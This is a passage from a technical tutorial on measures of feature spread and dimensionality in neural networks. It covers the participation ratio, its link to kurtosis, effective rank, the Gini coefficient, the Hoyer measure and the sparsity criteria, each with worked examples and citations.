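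Σ|vᵢ| / √(Σ vᵢ²)

The participation ratio is also defined as the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm. The square of this ratio is (Σ|vᵢ|)²/Σ vᵢ², the order-2 Hill number of the amplitude shares, so the two definitions differ in the choice of shares and by a square root.

The table compares the four quantities for feature A of the invented six-neuron layer. Feature A has the entries of the standard example plus one zero.

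| Formula | Usual name | Feature A | m equal entries among n |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Σv²)² / Σv⁴ | participation ratio, as a count | 2.33 | m |
| (Σv²)² / (n Σv⁴) | participation ratio, as a fraction | 0.39 | m/n |
| Σv⁴ / (Σv²)² | inverse participation ratio | 0.43 | 1/m |
| Σ\|v\| / √(Σv²) | participation ratio, as a ratio of norms | 1.96 | √m |

The fraction and the inverse participation ratio are easy to confuse because both range from 1/n to 1, and for feature A they are almost equal. However, the fraction rises as a feature becomes more spread out, while the inverse participation ratio falls. If a paper's definition is unclear, a reader can work out what its formula gives for m equal entries and compare the result with the last column.

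### Kurtosis and the score of a random direction

The participation ratio is closely related to kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's variance comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution.

Treat the N entries of a feature vector as a sample of numbers with mean zero. Their variance is then Σ vᵢ²/N and their average fourth power is Σ vᵢ⁴/N, so

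kurtosis = (Σ vᵢ⁴/N) / (Σ vᵢ²/N)² = N Σ vᵢ⁴ / (Σ vᵢ²)² = N / PR

and hence

PR = N / (3 + excess kurtosis)

A random direction has approximately Gaussian entries in the neuron basis, with an excess kurtosis close to zero. Its participation ratio is therefore about N/3, even though the random choice favors no neuron. The average of Σ eᵢ² over all directions is exactly 3/(N + 2), so the correction to N/3 is tiny in a wide layer. In a layer of 512 neurons, a random direction has a participation ratio of about 171.

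The value is so far below N because the squares of Gaussian numbers are very uneven. About 32 percent of the entries lie more than one standard deviation from zero, and these hold 80 percent of the energy. Other distributions with mean zero give different values:

| Entries | Kurtosis | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| equal size, half of them negative | 1 | N |
| one or more full periods of a sine wave | 1.5 | 0.67 N |
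| uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.8 | 0.56 N |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.33 N |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 6 | 0.17 N |

Physicists use some of these values as reference points. *Boson peak, elasticity, and glass transition temperature in polymer glasses* (2019) gives a fraction of 2/3 for an ideal sinusoidal plane wave. *Sparse random matrices and vibrational spectra of amorphous solids* (2011) finds that, in a random-matrix model of a glass, the fraction approaches 1/3 for modes that extend through the material but are not plane waves. The participation ratio can therefore distinguish an orderly extended wave from a disordered one.

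These values assume one number per unit. An atom in a real glass moves in three dimensions, so its energy share comes from the sum of three squared coordinates. This sum varies less from atom to atom than a single square does. With three independent Gaussian coordinates, the fraction is 3/5 instead of 1/3. Pooling a layer's neurons in groups of three before calculating the shares would have the same effect.

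The identity also requires the entries to have a mean of zero. If every entry is +1, the variance is zero and the kurtosis is undefined, but the participation ratio is N. If the mean is not zero, one can replace the kurtosis with the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, without subtracting the mean. Gaussian entries whose mean equals their standard deviation then give a participation ratio of 0.4 N. Such entries could arise for a feature that mostly excites neurons.

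If a feature has Gaussian entries on m neurons and is zero on the rest, its participation ratio is about m/3. A published value of 100 may therefore describe 100 equally loaded neurons or about 300 neurons with Gaussian loads. Both fit the definition of an effective number, but the value equals the number of neurons involved only in the first case.

*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) confirms the N/3 result in simulations of randomly wired recurrent networks, for vectors that come from the networks' own dynamics. The networks are chaotic, meaning that a tiny disturbance to their activity grows exponentially. The first Lyapunov vector, which has one entry per neuron, is the direction in which almost all small disturbances end up growing. In networks of 1,000 neurons, its average participation ratio was about N/3 for two different activation functions, regardless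 of connection strength. The vector's direction kept changing, but at any moment it was about as concentrated as a random vector.

### How the value grows with the number of neurons

A single participation ratio cannot show whether a feature belongs to a fixed group of neurons. A value of 100 in a layer of 1,000 neurons might come from 100 equally loaded neurons that would carry the feature in a layer of any size. It might also come from entries spread over all 1,000 neurons with a kurtosis of 10. In that case, a layer of 10,000 neurons with the same distribution of entries would give a value of 1,000.

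Physicists separate these cases by calculating the participation ratio for systems of several sizes. They call a vector localised if the value stays constant as N grows, and extended, or delocalised, if it grows in proportion to N. (For the fraction, the signs of the two cases are a fall in proportion to 1/N and a constant value.) Between them lies growth as a power of N:

PR ∝ N^α, with 0 < α < 1

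The exponent α is the slope of log PR against log N. By the kurtosis identity, entries with mean zero have kurtosis N/PR, which scales as N^(1−α). The kurtosis of an extended vector therefore stays constant as N grows, though it may be high, while an intermediate vector becomes increasingly dominated by its largest entries.

Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, found such an intermediate power. They simulated sparsely connected networks of spiking neurons, a model of circuits in the cerebral cortex in which excitation and inhibition roughly cancel. The networks were chaotic. To find out whether all neurons contributed equally to the chaos, they calculated the participation ratio of the first Lyapunov vector at each moment and averaged it over time. The power α was between 0.25 and 0.5 for average firing rates between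 1 and 10 spikes per second.

With these exponents, a network a hundred times larger has only 3 to 10 times as many neurons participating in the most unstable direction, so the fraction of participating neurons falls by a factor of 10 to 32. In classical examples of chaos in spatially extended systems, by contrast, the participation ratio is constant for large N. Monteforte and Wolf attribute the difference to the network's random wiring, which gives neurons no spatial neighbourhood to confine a disturbance.

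The groups of unstable neurons also changed constantly. Only a few neurons contributed much at any moment, but over a long period all contributed almost equally. The order of averaging therefore matters, because the average of the participation ratios is small, while the participation ratio of the neurons' average contributions would be close to N. For a learned feature, one can likewise calculate the spread of a per-neuron effect, such as that of ablation, on each input and then average the results, or average the effects first. The second method will give a much larger figure if different neurons matter on different inputs.

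*Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, 2024) later showed that the exponent α depends on the properties of single neurons. It used a neuron model with an adjustable sharpness of spike onset. As the onset became sharper, α fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the sharpness until it reached zero. Beyond that point, the average number of participating neurons no longer depended on network size, and the participation ratio dropped to nearly 1 during brief bursts of instability.

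Their results also show why measurements at a single network size can mislead. In a network of fixed size, sharpening the onset much further made the participation ratio rise again, until it reached N exactly where the network stopped being chaotic. Two networks of the same size could have similar participation ratios even though they are in quite different regimes.

To apply this test to a learned feature, one would train the same architecture at several widths, find the feature in each network and fit the slope. This is harder than in physics, where researchers can build the same kind of system at any size. Training may produce a different solution in a wider layer, and an autoencoder may split one feature of the narrow network into several in the wide one. The widths also need to span a large range. Doubling the width raises the participation ratio by a factor of 2 for α = 1 and 1.74 for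 α = 0.8, and variation between training runs could easily hide that difference.

### Training data and localised receptive fields

The participation ratio can also describe which inputs a neuron responds to. Many neurons in the early stages of vision, touch and hearing respond only to a small, contiguous region of their input. These localised receptive fields also appear in image classifiers trained without an explicit pressure towards sparse or independent responses, although researchers have often explained the fields by such a pressure.

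Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, looked for the cause in the statistics of the data. They used Ingrosso and Goldt's 2022 task, in which a network must distinguish two kinds of artificial signal. Nearby positions in each signal have correlated values, and the correlations extend further in one kind than the other. The simplest version of the network is a single ReLU neuron with one weight per position.

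The researchers generated the signals in several ways, which let them keep the correlations similar while changing the distribution of values at each position. At one extreme every value was either −1 or +1, which gives the lowest possible excess kurtosis, −2. Other signals had Gaussian values, with an excess of 0, or heavy-tailed values with a positive excess. After training the neuron from 30 random starting points for each type of data, they calculated the inverse participation ratio of its weights:

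IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

It was close to 1 when the data had negative excess kurtosis and nearly 0 when the excess was positive. The starting weights made very little difference, and two ways of generating the data gave similar curves.

These values describe one neuron's incoming weights, so they count input positions, not the neurons that carry a feature. An inverse participation ratio near 1 means a single position holds nearly all the energy. Values near 0 are harder to interpret because taking the reciprocal gives all widely spread vectors similar small values. With 40 positions, a sinusoidal pattern of weights has an inverse of about 0.04, and a random Gaussian pattern has one of about 0.08. Both are close to 0, although they correspond to counts of about 27 and 13 positions.

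In this result, data with light tails produce weights with very heavy tails. By the kurtosis identity, an inverse participation ratio near 1 means that the weights have a kurtosis near N.

To explain this, Lufkin and colleagues derived an equation for how the weights change early in training. It assumes that distant positions are nearly independent, that all positions have the same statistics and that flipping the sign of a signal leaves its probability unchanged, along with some simplifying approximations. For a large number of positions, the equation is

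(2/τ) dw/dt = φ( C₁w / √(wᵀC₁w) ) − (C₀ + C₁)w

where τ is the learning rate and C₀ and C₁ are the covariance matrices of the signals with short and long correlations. The second term depends only on correlations and keeps the weights from growing without limit. The first term controls their shape. Multiplying by C₁ replaces each weight with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the function φ then determines how strongly each neighbourhood grows.

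For data with variance 1 and excess kurtosis k, expanding φ to third order gives

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) × (a − (k/6) a³)

If k is negative, the cubic term speeds the growth of neighbourhoods whose weights are already large, so they pull further ahead of the others. If k is positive, the cubic term limits the largest weights, and the pattern stays spread out. The analytical claim is therefore that, with enough positions, a sufficiently negative excess kurtosis leads to a localised receptive field and a sufficiently positive one prevents localisation. When k is near zero, the approximation does not determine the outcome, since φ may curve one way for small a and the other way for large a.

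The equation also predicted where the localised field would form. For data with values of ±1, the predicted and simulated peaks were at exactly the same position in 26 of 28 runs. Since the derivation strictly holds only until the weights become localised, this agreement strongly supports the idea that the early dynamics determine the outcome.

The rule also held in networks with ten hidden neurons and fixed output weights. Data with an excess kurtosis of −0.93 produced sharply localised fields, and data with an excess kurtosis of 3.28 produced slow oscillations. When the output weights could also change, localisation was less consistent, and some neurons developed oscillating fields even on data with negative excess kurtosis.

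The sign of the data's excess kurtosis predicts whether the participation ratio will be low or high only when the learning rule is also specified. Lufkin and colleagues applied independent component analysis, a standard method that looks for directions in which the data are as non-Gaussian as possible, to signals with an excess kurtosis of 7.66. It produced localised fields, although the single neuron would not be expected to do so on such data.

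The participation ratio also doesn't measure whether the large weights are next to each other, which is part of what neuroscientists mean by a localised receptive field. Shuffling the weights among the positions leaves the ratio unchanged, so five large weights in a row give the same value as five scattered across the input. In this experiment, the researchers could see from the plotted weights that the large ones were adjacent. A feature vector has no such arrangement to check, because the neurons of an ordinary fully connected layer have no natural order.

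## Effective rank and the participation ratio of a spectrum

A researcher has to find a feature vector before measuring its spread. Many papers skip this step and apply the same formulas to the variance of a layer's activity along different directions, which gives an effective number of directions rather than neurons.

### From activations to shares of variance

One begins by running N inputs through the network and writing a layer's activations as a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) usually counts as one input. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, treat all the tokens in a batch as independent samples and ignore their order. Here is an invented layer with two neurons and four inputs:

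| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Input 4 | 3 | 5 |

The next step is to subtract each neuron's mean, which is 4 for both. This leaves the rows (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix is then

Σ = XᵀX / (N − 1)

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of each neuron, here 20/3, and the other entries are the covariances between neurons, here 16/3. The covariance is positive because the two neurons' activations tend to rise and fall together.

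The eigenvectors of Σ are directions that Σ stretches without turning. As Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain, they are the principal components of the data, a set of perpendicular directions in order of variance, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. In the example, the direction (1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 12 and the direction (1, −1) has one of 4/3. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the shares of variance:

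pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ

These are 0.9 and 0.1. The spectral participation ratio is the order-2 Hill number of the shares:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.22

Both neurons vary equally, but their activity is mostly along one direction.

Without mean subtraction, the shares in the example would be 0.976 and 0.024, and the participation ratio would be 1.05, because the average activation would count as a direction of its own.

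The effective number of dimensions doesn't specify the shape of the data. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) gives the example of a three-dimensional ellipsoid that has exactly two effective dimensions but isn't a flat disc. Curvature also affects the count. Points spaced evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 because they vary equally in two directions, even though a single angle determines each point's position.

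### Singular values or eigenvalues

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, were working on signal-processing problems in which one looks for the parameters that make a matrix lose rank. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. It is always a whole number, so methods that follow a gradient cannot minimise it. Their replacement changes continuously. It uses the singular values σₖ of the matrix, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions:

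pₖ = σₖ / Σσⱼ

erank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The original definition normalises the singular values, not their squares. The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which it reaches only if all the non-zero singular values are equal. An example in the original paper uses a 4 × 4 matrix to describe four variables in a ring, with a correlation of ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposite variables. For ρ = 0.9, the matrix has rank 4 but an effective rank of only 1.49.

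Later papers often compute the effective rank from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* does so, for example, as does *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), which cites Roy and Vetterli for the formula. The two versions are related by

λₖ = σₖ² / (N − 1)

where σₖ is a singular value of the centred activation table X. The factor N − 1 cancels when one computes the shares, but the square does not. A covariance matrix's singular values are its eigenvalues, so the later papers are using the original definition on a different matrix. Their figures are not comparable with the effective rank of X itself.

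Suppose that X has the singular values 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The arithmetic is then the same as for the standard feature vector, with amplitude shares for singular values and energy shares for eigenvalues:

| Shares computed from | Exponential of entropy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| singular values (4, 2, 2, 1, 1) | 4.35 | 3.85 |
| their squares, proportional to the covariance eigenvalues (16, 4, 4, 1, 1) | 3.08 | 2.33 |

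Roy and Vetterli's interpretation of the effective rank is a reason to compute it from the covariance matrix rather than from X. They use a theorem by L. L. Campbell about approximating products of many independent random vectors, in which the number of significant coefficients per vector approaches the effective rank. In this argument, the σₖ are the variances of each vector's uncorrelated components. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are such variances, whereas the singular values of X are proportional to standard deviations. The effective rank of X still describes how evenly X stretches space, but Campbell's theorem doesn't show that it is the number of significant dimensions in the data.

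The participation ratio is also ambiguous, because it can be computed from singular values or their squares. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared singular values of the connections between 18,028 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. The participation ratio divided by the number of neurons was 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a matrix of independent random connections. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) uses unsquared singular values for a matrix of regression coefficients. With unsquared values, the random matrix would have a value of 0.72.

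The names also overlap, since Balduzzi uses "effective rank" for the order-2 formula and Clark and colleagues use it for a quantity derived from a participation ratio. The stable rank, which the GRPO paper also reports, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For a centred table, this is the Hill number of infinite order, which is 26/16 ≈ 1.63 in the example.

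### Why the entropy version is larger

When both measures use the same shares, the participation ratio never exceeds the exponential of the entropy H. They are the Hill numbers of orders 2 and 1, and a Hill number never rises with the order. For these two orders, Jensen's inequality gives the result in one step, because the logarithm is concave:

−H = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ≤ ln(Σ pᵢ²) = −ln PR

The condition that both measures use the same shares is essential, because a participation ratio computed from singular values can exceed an entropy-based rank computed from eigenvalues, as in the table (3.85 against 3.08). If a paper reports a participation ratio above its effective rank for the same activations, it must have computed the two from different shares.

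There is no fixed limit on how far apart the two can be. Suppose that one direction has half of the variance and m others share the other half equally. The entropy is ln 2 + ½ ln m, so its exponential is 2√m, while the participation ratio is 4m/(m + 1):

| Small directions | Exponential of entropy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.96 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 4.00 |

The difference comes from how each formula weights a small share of the variance. A direction with a thousandth of the variance adds 0.0069 to the entropy but only 0.000001 to the sum of squares. A thousand such directions would add 6.9 to the entropy and 0.001 to the sum of squares. The entropy therefore grows with the number of small directions, while the sum of squares depends almost entirely on the large ones.

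Effective rank and the participation ratio can differ greatly on real data. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to write metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times per model and topic, and embedded each response as a vector. For the 750 responses on a topic, the effective rank of the covariance matrix averaged 43.7 and the participation ratio averaged 13.8. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised these values to 120.2 and 44.8. The participation ratio rose by a larger factor, which suggests that the prompt weakened the few dominant directions as well as lengthening the tail of the spectrum.

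Del Giudice found a smaller gap between the two measures in 30 personality scores from 617,180 Americans. Using correlations rather than covariances, the entropy version was 17.47 and the participation ratio was 10.78. He recommends the entropy version for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate. For a network layer, the better choice depends on whether the directions with small eigenvalues contain features or noise, which we cannot determine from the eigenvalues alone.

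### Rotating the axes changes nothing

Neither measure can show whether a feature sits in one neuron or is spread over all of them. Suppose one rotates every activation vector by the same rotation matrix R. The covariance matrix becomes RΣRᵀ. If u was an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, then

(RΣRᵀ)(Ru) = RΣu = λ(Ru)

so Ru is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue. The directions have turned but the variances along them are the same, and so are the effective rank and the participation ratio.

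Consider a layer of four neurons with four independent features of equal variance. In a localised version of this layer, each feature has a neuron to itself. In a distributed version, the feature vectors are

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

and every neuron carries all four features equally. These vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the two layers have the same covariance matrix, with four equal eigenvalues. The effective rank and the spectral participation ratio are 4 in both. The participation ratio of each feature vector, however, is 1 in the localised layer and 4 in the distributed one. All the neurons are monosemantic in one layer and polysemantic in the other, without any superposition. Bereska and colleagues list such a rotation of the features relative to the neurons among the causes of polysemanticity.

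If a layer had only one feature, both spectral measures would be 1, even if the feature were spread evenly over a thousand neurons. The spectral participation ratio, whether low or high, is therefore not evidence of how localised or distributed the features are.

Some researchers rescale every neuron to a variance of 1 before computing the eigenvalues, which means using the correlation matrix. This version does depend on the axes. In the invented two-neuron layer, where the neurons have a correlation of 0.8, the participation ratio is still 1.22. Rotating the axes onto the principal components makes the neurons uncorrelated and raises the value to 2. But this version still counts directions, and the localised and distributed layers above would both score 4.

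Two of the random recurrent networks that Clark and colleagues analysed can look identical when measured one neuron at a time and still differ greatly in the dimension of their activity. How a typical neuron's activity fluctuates over time depends on the overall strength of the connections, but the dimension of the whole network's activity also depends on how many patterns of connections dominate.

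### More features than dimensions

A layer of n neurons has an n × n covariance matrix with n eigenvalues, so no Hill number of their shares can exceed n. (With fewer inputs than neurons the limit is lower still, since N inputs give at most N − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out.)

The limit matters in superposition. Take five independent features of equal variance in a layer with two dimensions, and suppose that their vectors point in evenly spaced directions, like the spokes of a wheel. Adding up the variance that each feature contributes gives

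Σ = σ² Σ wₖwₖᵀ = (5/2)σ² I

where the wₖ are the five unit vectors, σ² is the variance of each feature's strength and I is the identity matrix. The two eigenvalues are equal, so both measures are 2. They would also be 2 for two perpendicular features or for five hundred evenly spaced ones. Only the total variance would differ, and dividing by the sum removes it.

The covariance matrix contains no information about the number of features, because it describes only the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. Methods that can count more features than neurons, such as sparse autoencoders, rely on few features being active at once.

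### Comparing layers, detecting collapse and measuring capacity

The spectral measures are useful for questions about a layer as a whole. They need no labels or list of features, and rotation does not change them, which helps when comparing layers whose axes have no common meaning. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracks the effective rank across the layers of a language model and defines the layer with the lowest value as a bottleneck. Its covariance matrix has a row and column for each position in the text, so the effective rank counts patterns across positions instead of directions among neurons.

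In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model and measured its MLP activations before and after the nonlinear function. The variance was concentrated in a few directions before the function and spread over more directions after it. The smooth function GELU took longer than ReLU to produce this effect but ended with a higher participation ratio.

Researchers also use these measures to look for representation collapse, in which a layer's activity shrinks to a few directions. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety, in that order. The effective rank, as a fraction of the number of dimensions, fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and the model's score after brief training on a new task fell from 71.0 to 60.7. They conclude that collapse predicts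 difficulty in learning later tasks. But these figures come from five checkpoints of one training sequence, and anything else that changed steadily from stage to stage would have predicted the decline equally well.

A fall in dimension can also indicate successful learning. Ratzon and Barak trained networks to predict where a move along a line of positions would lead, using codes that did not indicate which positions were neighbours. When the training included only short moves, the last hidden layer remained high-dimensional. When the longest move was large enough relative to the line, the participation ratio dropped sharply and the activations followed the order of the positions. The networks could have solved the task without this order, so accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

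Some kinds of collapse leave both measures unchanged. If all activations move towards their mean by the same factor, the eigenvalues shrink in proportion and each keeps its share of the total variance. Schaeffer and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Of the 12 topics, "time" produced the most similar metaphors within each model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.854, yet it had the second-highest effective rank and the highest participation ratio because the small remaining differences pointed in many directions. A study of collapse should therefore also report the total variance.

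The third use is to estimate how much of a layer's capacity a network uses. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small LLaMA-style models with MLP layers between one and eight times as wide as the model's embeddings. They fitted both measures as powers of the width:

| Model size | Exponent for exp(H) | Exponent for PR | Increase in exp(H) when width doubles | Increase in PR when width doubles |
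|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.83 times | 1.36 times |
| 130 million | 1.07 | 0.60 | 2.10 times | 1.52 times |
| 250 million | 0.87 | 0.41 | 1.83 times | 1.33 times |

The number of directions with some variance thus grew almost in proportion to the width, while the number of dominant directions grew much more slowly. The exponents for the participation ratio are uncertain because the fits for the smallest and largest models explained only about a quarter of the variation, but the gap between the two measures appears at all three sizes.

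Jha and Reagen conclude that wide layers leave much of their space underused and suggest pruning the low-variance directions. This assumes that those directions contribute little to the network's output, which the spectrum cannot establish. Yet they cite a finding by Staats and colleagues that small singular values encode critical information in trained transformers. Testing whether a direction matters requires removing it and measuring how the output changes.

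## The Gini coefficient and the criteria for a good sparsity measure

Papers on sparse representations often report how unequal a vector's entries are rather than an effective number. Many use the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to measure inequality in income and wealth. It is 0 when all neurons carry a feature equally and close to 1 when one neuron among many carries everything. Like a Hill number, it is calculated from each neuron's share of the feature, but it also depends on the total number of neurons in the layer, including those that don't carry the feature.

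### The Lorenz curve

To calculate the coefficient, one lines up the neurons from the smallest amplitude share to the largest and keeps a running total. The Lorenz curve plots this total against the fraction of neurons included so far. For the standard example (4, 2, 2, 1, 1), with no other neurons in the layer, it passes through these points:

| Fraction of neurons | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
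|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of amplitude | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

With equal shares the curve would be the diagonal. The Gini coefficient G is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. Since the area under the diagonal is ½, this equals 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the curve. Goswami, Murthy and Das (2016), in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*, derive the formula by cutting B into a triangle and a row of trapeziums, one piece per neuron. In the example the pieces have a width of 0.2 and average heights of 0.05, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, so B is 0.36 and G is 0.28. For N neurons, with p₍ₖ₎ as the k-th smallest share, the same calculation gives

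G = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (N − k + ½) / N

The Gini coefficient can also be defined without a curve, as the average absolute difference between the loads of two neurons drawn at random with replacement, divided by twice the average load. In the example this is 1.12/4, or 0.28 again.

If three neurons that don't carry the feature are added, the Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first three eighths of the horizontal axis, and G rises to 0.55. In a layer of 800 neurons, G would be 0.9955. The feature occupies the same five neurons in the same proportions in all three layers, so every Hill number stays the same.

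The coefficient has a maximum of G = 1 − 1/N, which occurs when a feature is on a single neuron. Some authors multiply by N/(N − 1) to make the maximum exactly 1. Wessa (2026), in *Concentration*, lists this version as the coefficient of concentration. For five neurons, the correction changes a coefficient of 0.28 to 0.35.

### Converting the coefficient to a count

Suppose that K of the N neurons share a feature equally and the others have none of it. The Lorenz curve is flat up to 1 − K/N and then rises in a straight line to 1. The triangle under it has an area of K/(2N), so

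G = 1 − K/N

and K = N(1 − G). N(1 − G) is therefore the effective number that belongs to the Gini coefficient. For the example it is 5 × 0.72, 8 × 0.45 or 800 × 0.0045, and each of these is 3.6.

This Gini count no longer depends on the width of the layer. If one ranks the neurons from the largest share (r = 1) to the smallest, the formula becomes

N(1 − G) = 2 Σ r pᵣ − 1

and neurons with no share contribute nothing. In the example the sum is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, which gives 3.6. With energy shares the count is 2.46.

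Economists who study market power have long used the reciprocal of the Gini count, under the names Rosenbluth index and Tideman–Hall index. Wessa's worked example has 13 numbers with a Gini coefficient of 0.0581 and a Rosenbluth index of 0.0817, which matches 1/(13 × (1 − 0.0581)). *The Measurement of Inequality, Concentration, and Diversification* treats the reciprocal of a concentration index as a measure of diversification, and the reciprocal of the Tideman–Hall index is the Gini count.

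The same economists have a reason to prefer the count to the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for both two equal firms and a hundred equal firms, although the first market is far more concentrated. du Pisanie (2013), in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, used concentration curves to check the common indices on hypothetical markets. A concentration curve plots the cumulative share of the firms, ranked from largest to smallest, against the number of firms, whereas a Lorenz curve uses the fraction of firms. If one market's curve lies above another's throughout, an index should show that market as more concentrated. The sum of squared shares, the entropy, the Rosenbluth index and the "numbers equivalents", which are Hill numbers under another name, all met the criteria. The Gini coefficient and the entropy divided by its maximum did not always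 meet them.

This objection matters when a researcher compares layers of different widths, or calculates the coefficient only over the neurons that carry each feature. In the second case, a feature on two equally loaded neurons would have G = 0, below the 0.28 of the standard example, and would seem more widely spread than that example. The objection does not matter when the coefficient is calculated over all the neurons in one layer, because N is fixed and the coefficient ranks features in the same order as the count.

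Concentration curves also show when the choice of measure can affect which feature ranks as more widely spread. If two features' curves don't cross, the Gini count and the Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2 all rank the features the same way. For three equally loaded neurons, the cumulative shares are 0.33, 0.67 and 1. For the amplitude shares of the standard example, they are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. These curves cross after the first neuron, which is why Hill numbers of high and low order rank the two features differently.

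The Gini count can be higher or lower than the Hill number of a given order. In the standard example it is 3.6, a little below the order-2 value of 3.85. But if one neuron has half of the amplitude and a hundred others share the rest equally, the Gini count is 51.5, compared with 20 for order 1 and 3.96 for order 2. The Gini count is so much higher here because it weights each share by rank. Moving one percent of the total amplitude from the first neuron to a hundred neurons that had none, in equal shares of 0.0001, adds 3 to the count. A long tail of small entries therefore has a large effect, which is a serious drawback if the tail is noise.

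The Gini count of a vector also cannot be calculated from the Gini counts of its non-overlapping parts and their shares of the total, whereas every Hill number can be calculated this way from the Hill numbers of the parts. For example, entries of (6, 6) and of (8, 2, 2) both have a Gini count of 2 and a total of 12. Adding one neuron with an entry of 3 to each gives counts of 2.60 and 2.73, even though the parts have the same counts and shares in both cases. For a feature that extends over several layers, the Gini count therefore has to be calculated from all the entries at once.

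### The Hoyer measure

Patrick Hoyer introduced another measure between 0 and 1 in a 2004 paper on factorising matrices:

Hoyer = (√N − Σ|vᵢ| / √Σvᵢ²) / (√N − 1)

SAS's *Hoyer's sparseness measure* (2026) points out that the original paper neither explains nor motivates this formula. It is easier to understand through Hill numbers. The ratio in the numerator, the l1 norm divided by the l2 norm, is the square root of D₂, the order-2 Hill number of the amplitude shares. Hence

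Hoyer = (√N − √D₂) / (√N − 1)

The measure is 0 when D₂ = N and 1 when D₂ = 1, and in between it is a straight-line function of √D₂. For the standard example it is 0.22 in a layer of 5 neurons, 0.47 in a layer of 8 and 0.96 in a layer of 800. A reader who knows the width can undo the conversion:

D₂ = (√N − Hoyer × (√N − 1))²

D₂ is also useful in compressed sensing, where engineers reconstruct a signal from a small number of measurements and need to know how many of its entries matter. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* proposes estimating D₂, in the form (Σ|vᵢ|)²/Σvᵢ², because the number of non-zero entries is unstable when real entries are never exactly zero.

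### Six criteria

Researchers have tried to choose between sparsity measures by listing the properties a good one should have. The most influential list is in Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), which treats the sizes of a vector's entries as the wealth of individuals, so that a sparse vector corresponds to an unequal society. Four of its six criteria go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on incomes, and the other two come from a 2004 paper by Rickard and Fallon.

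- Robin Hood: moving some amount from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
- Scaling: multiplying all entries by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless all entries were already equal.
- Cloning: joining a vector to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once an entry is large enough, making it still larger raises sparsity.
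- Babies: adding an entry of zero raises sparsity.

Dalton's original version of the second criterion held that multiplying every income by a constant should reduce inequality, but later economists replaced it with the requirement above. A measure that meets the new requirement can jump between its extremes when a vector is close to zero. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (2015) illustrates this with two-entry vectors. However small ε is, (ε, ε) has a sparsity of 0 and (ε, 0) has a sparsity of 1. The value of a scale-invariant measure is therefore not very informative for a feature that barely affects any neuron.

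Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures, some by proof and others by small counterexamples. Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. The Hoyer measure came second, failing only Cloning.

The six criteria are not independent, and Hurley and Rickard prove two of the connections. One is that a measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates. Taking the same small fraction from every entry except the largest, and adding the total to the largest, is a series of Robin Hood steps in reverse, so sparsity rises. The whole vector can then be multiplied by a number that restores the other entries, which leaves sparsity unchanged because the measure satisfies Scaling. After both steps, only the largest entry has grown.

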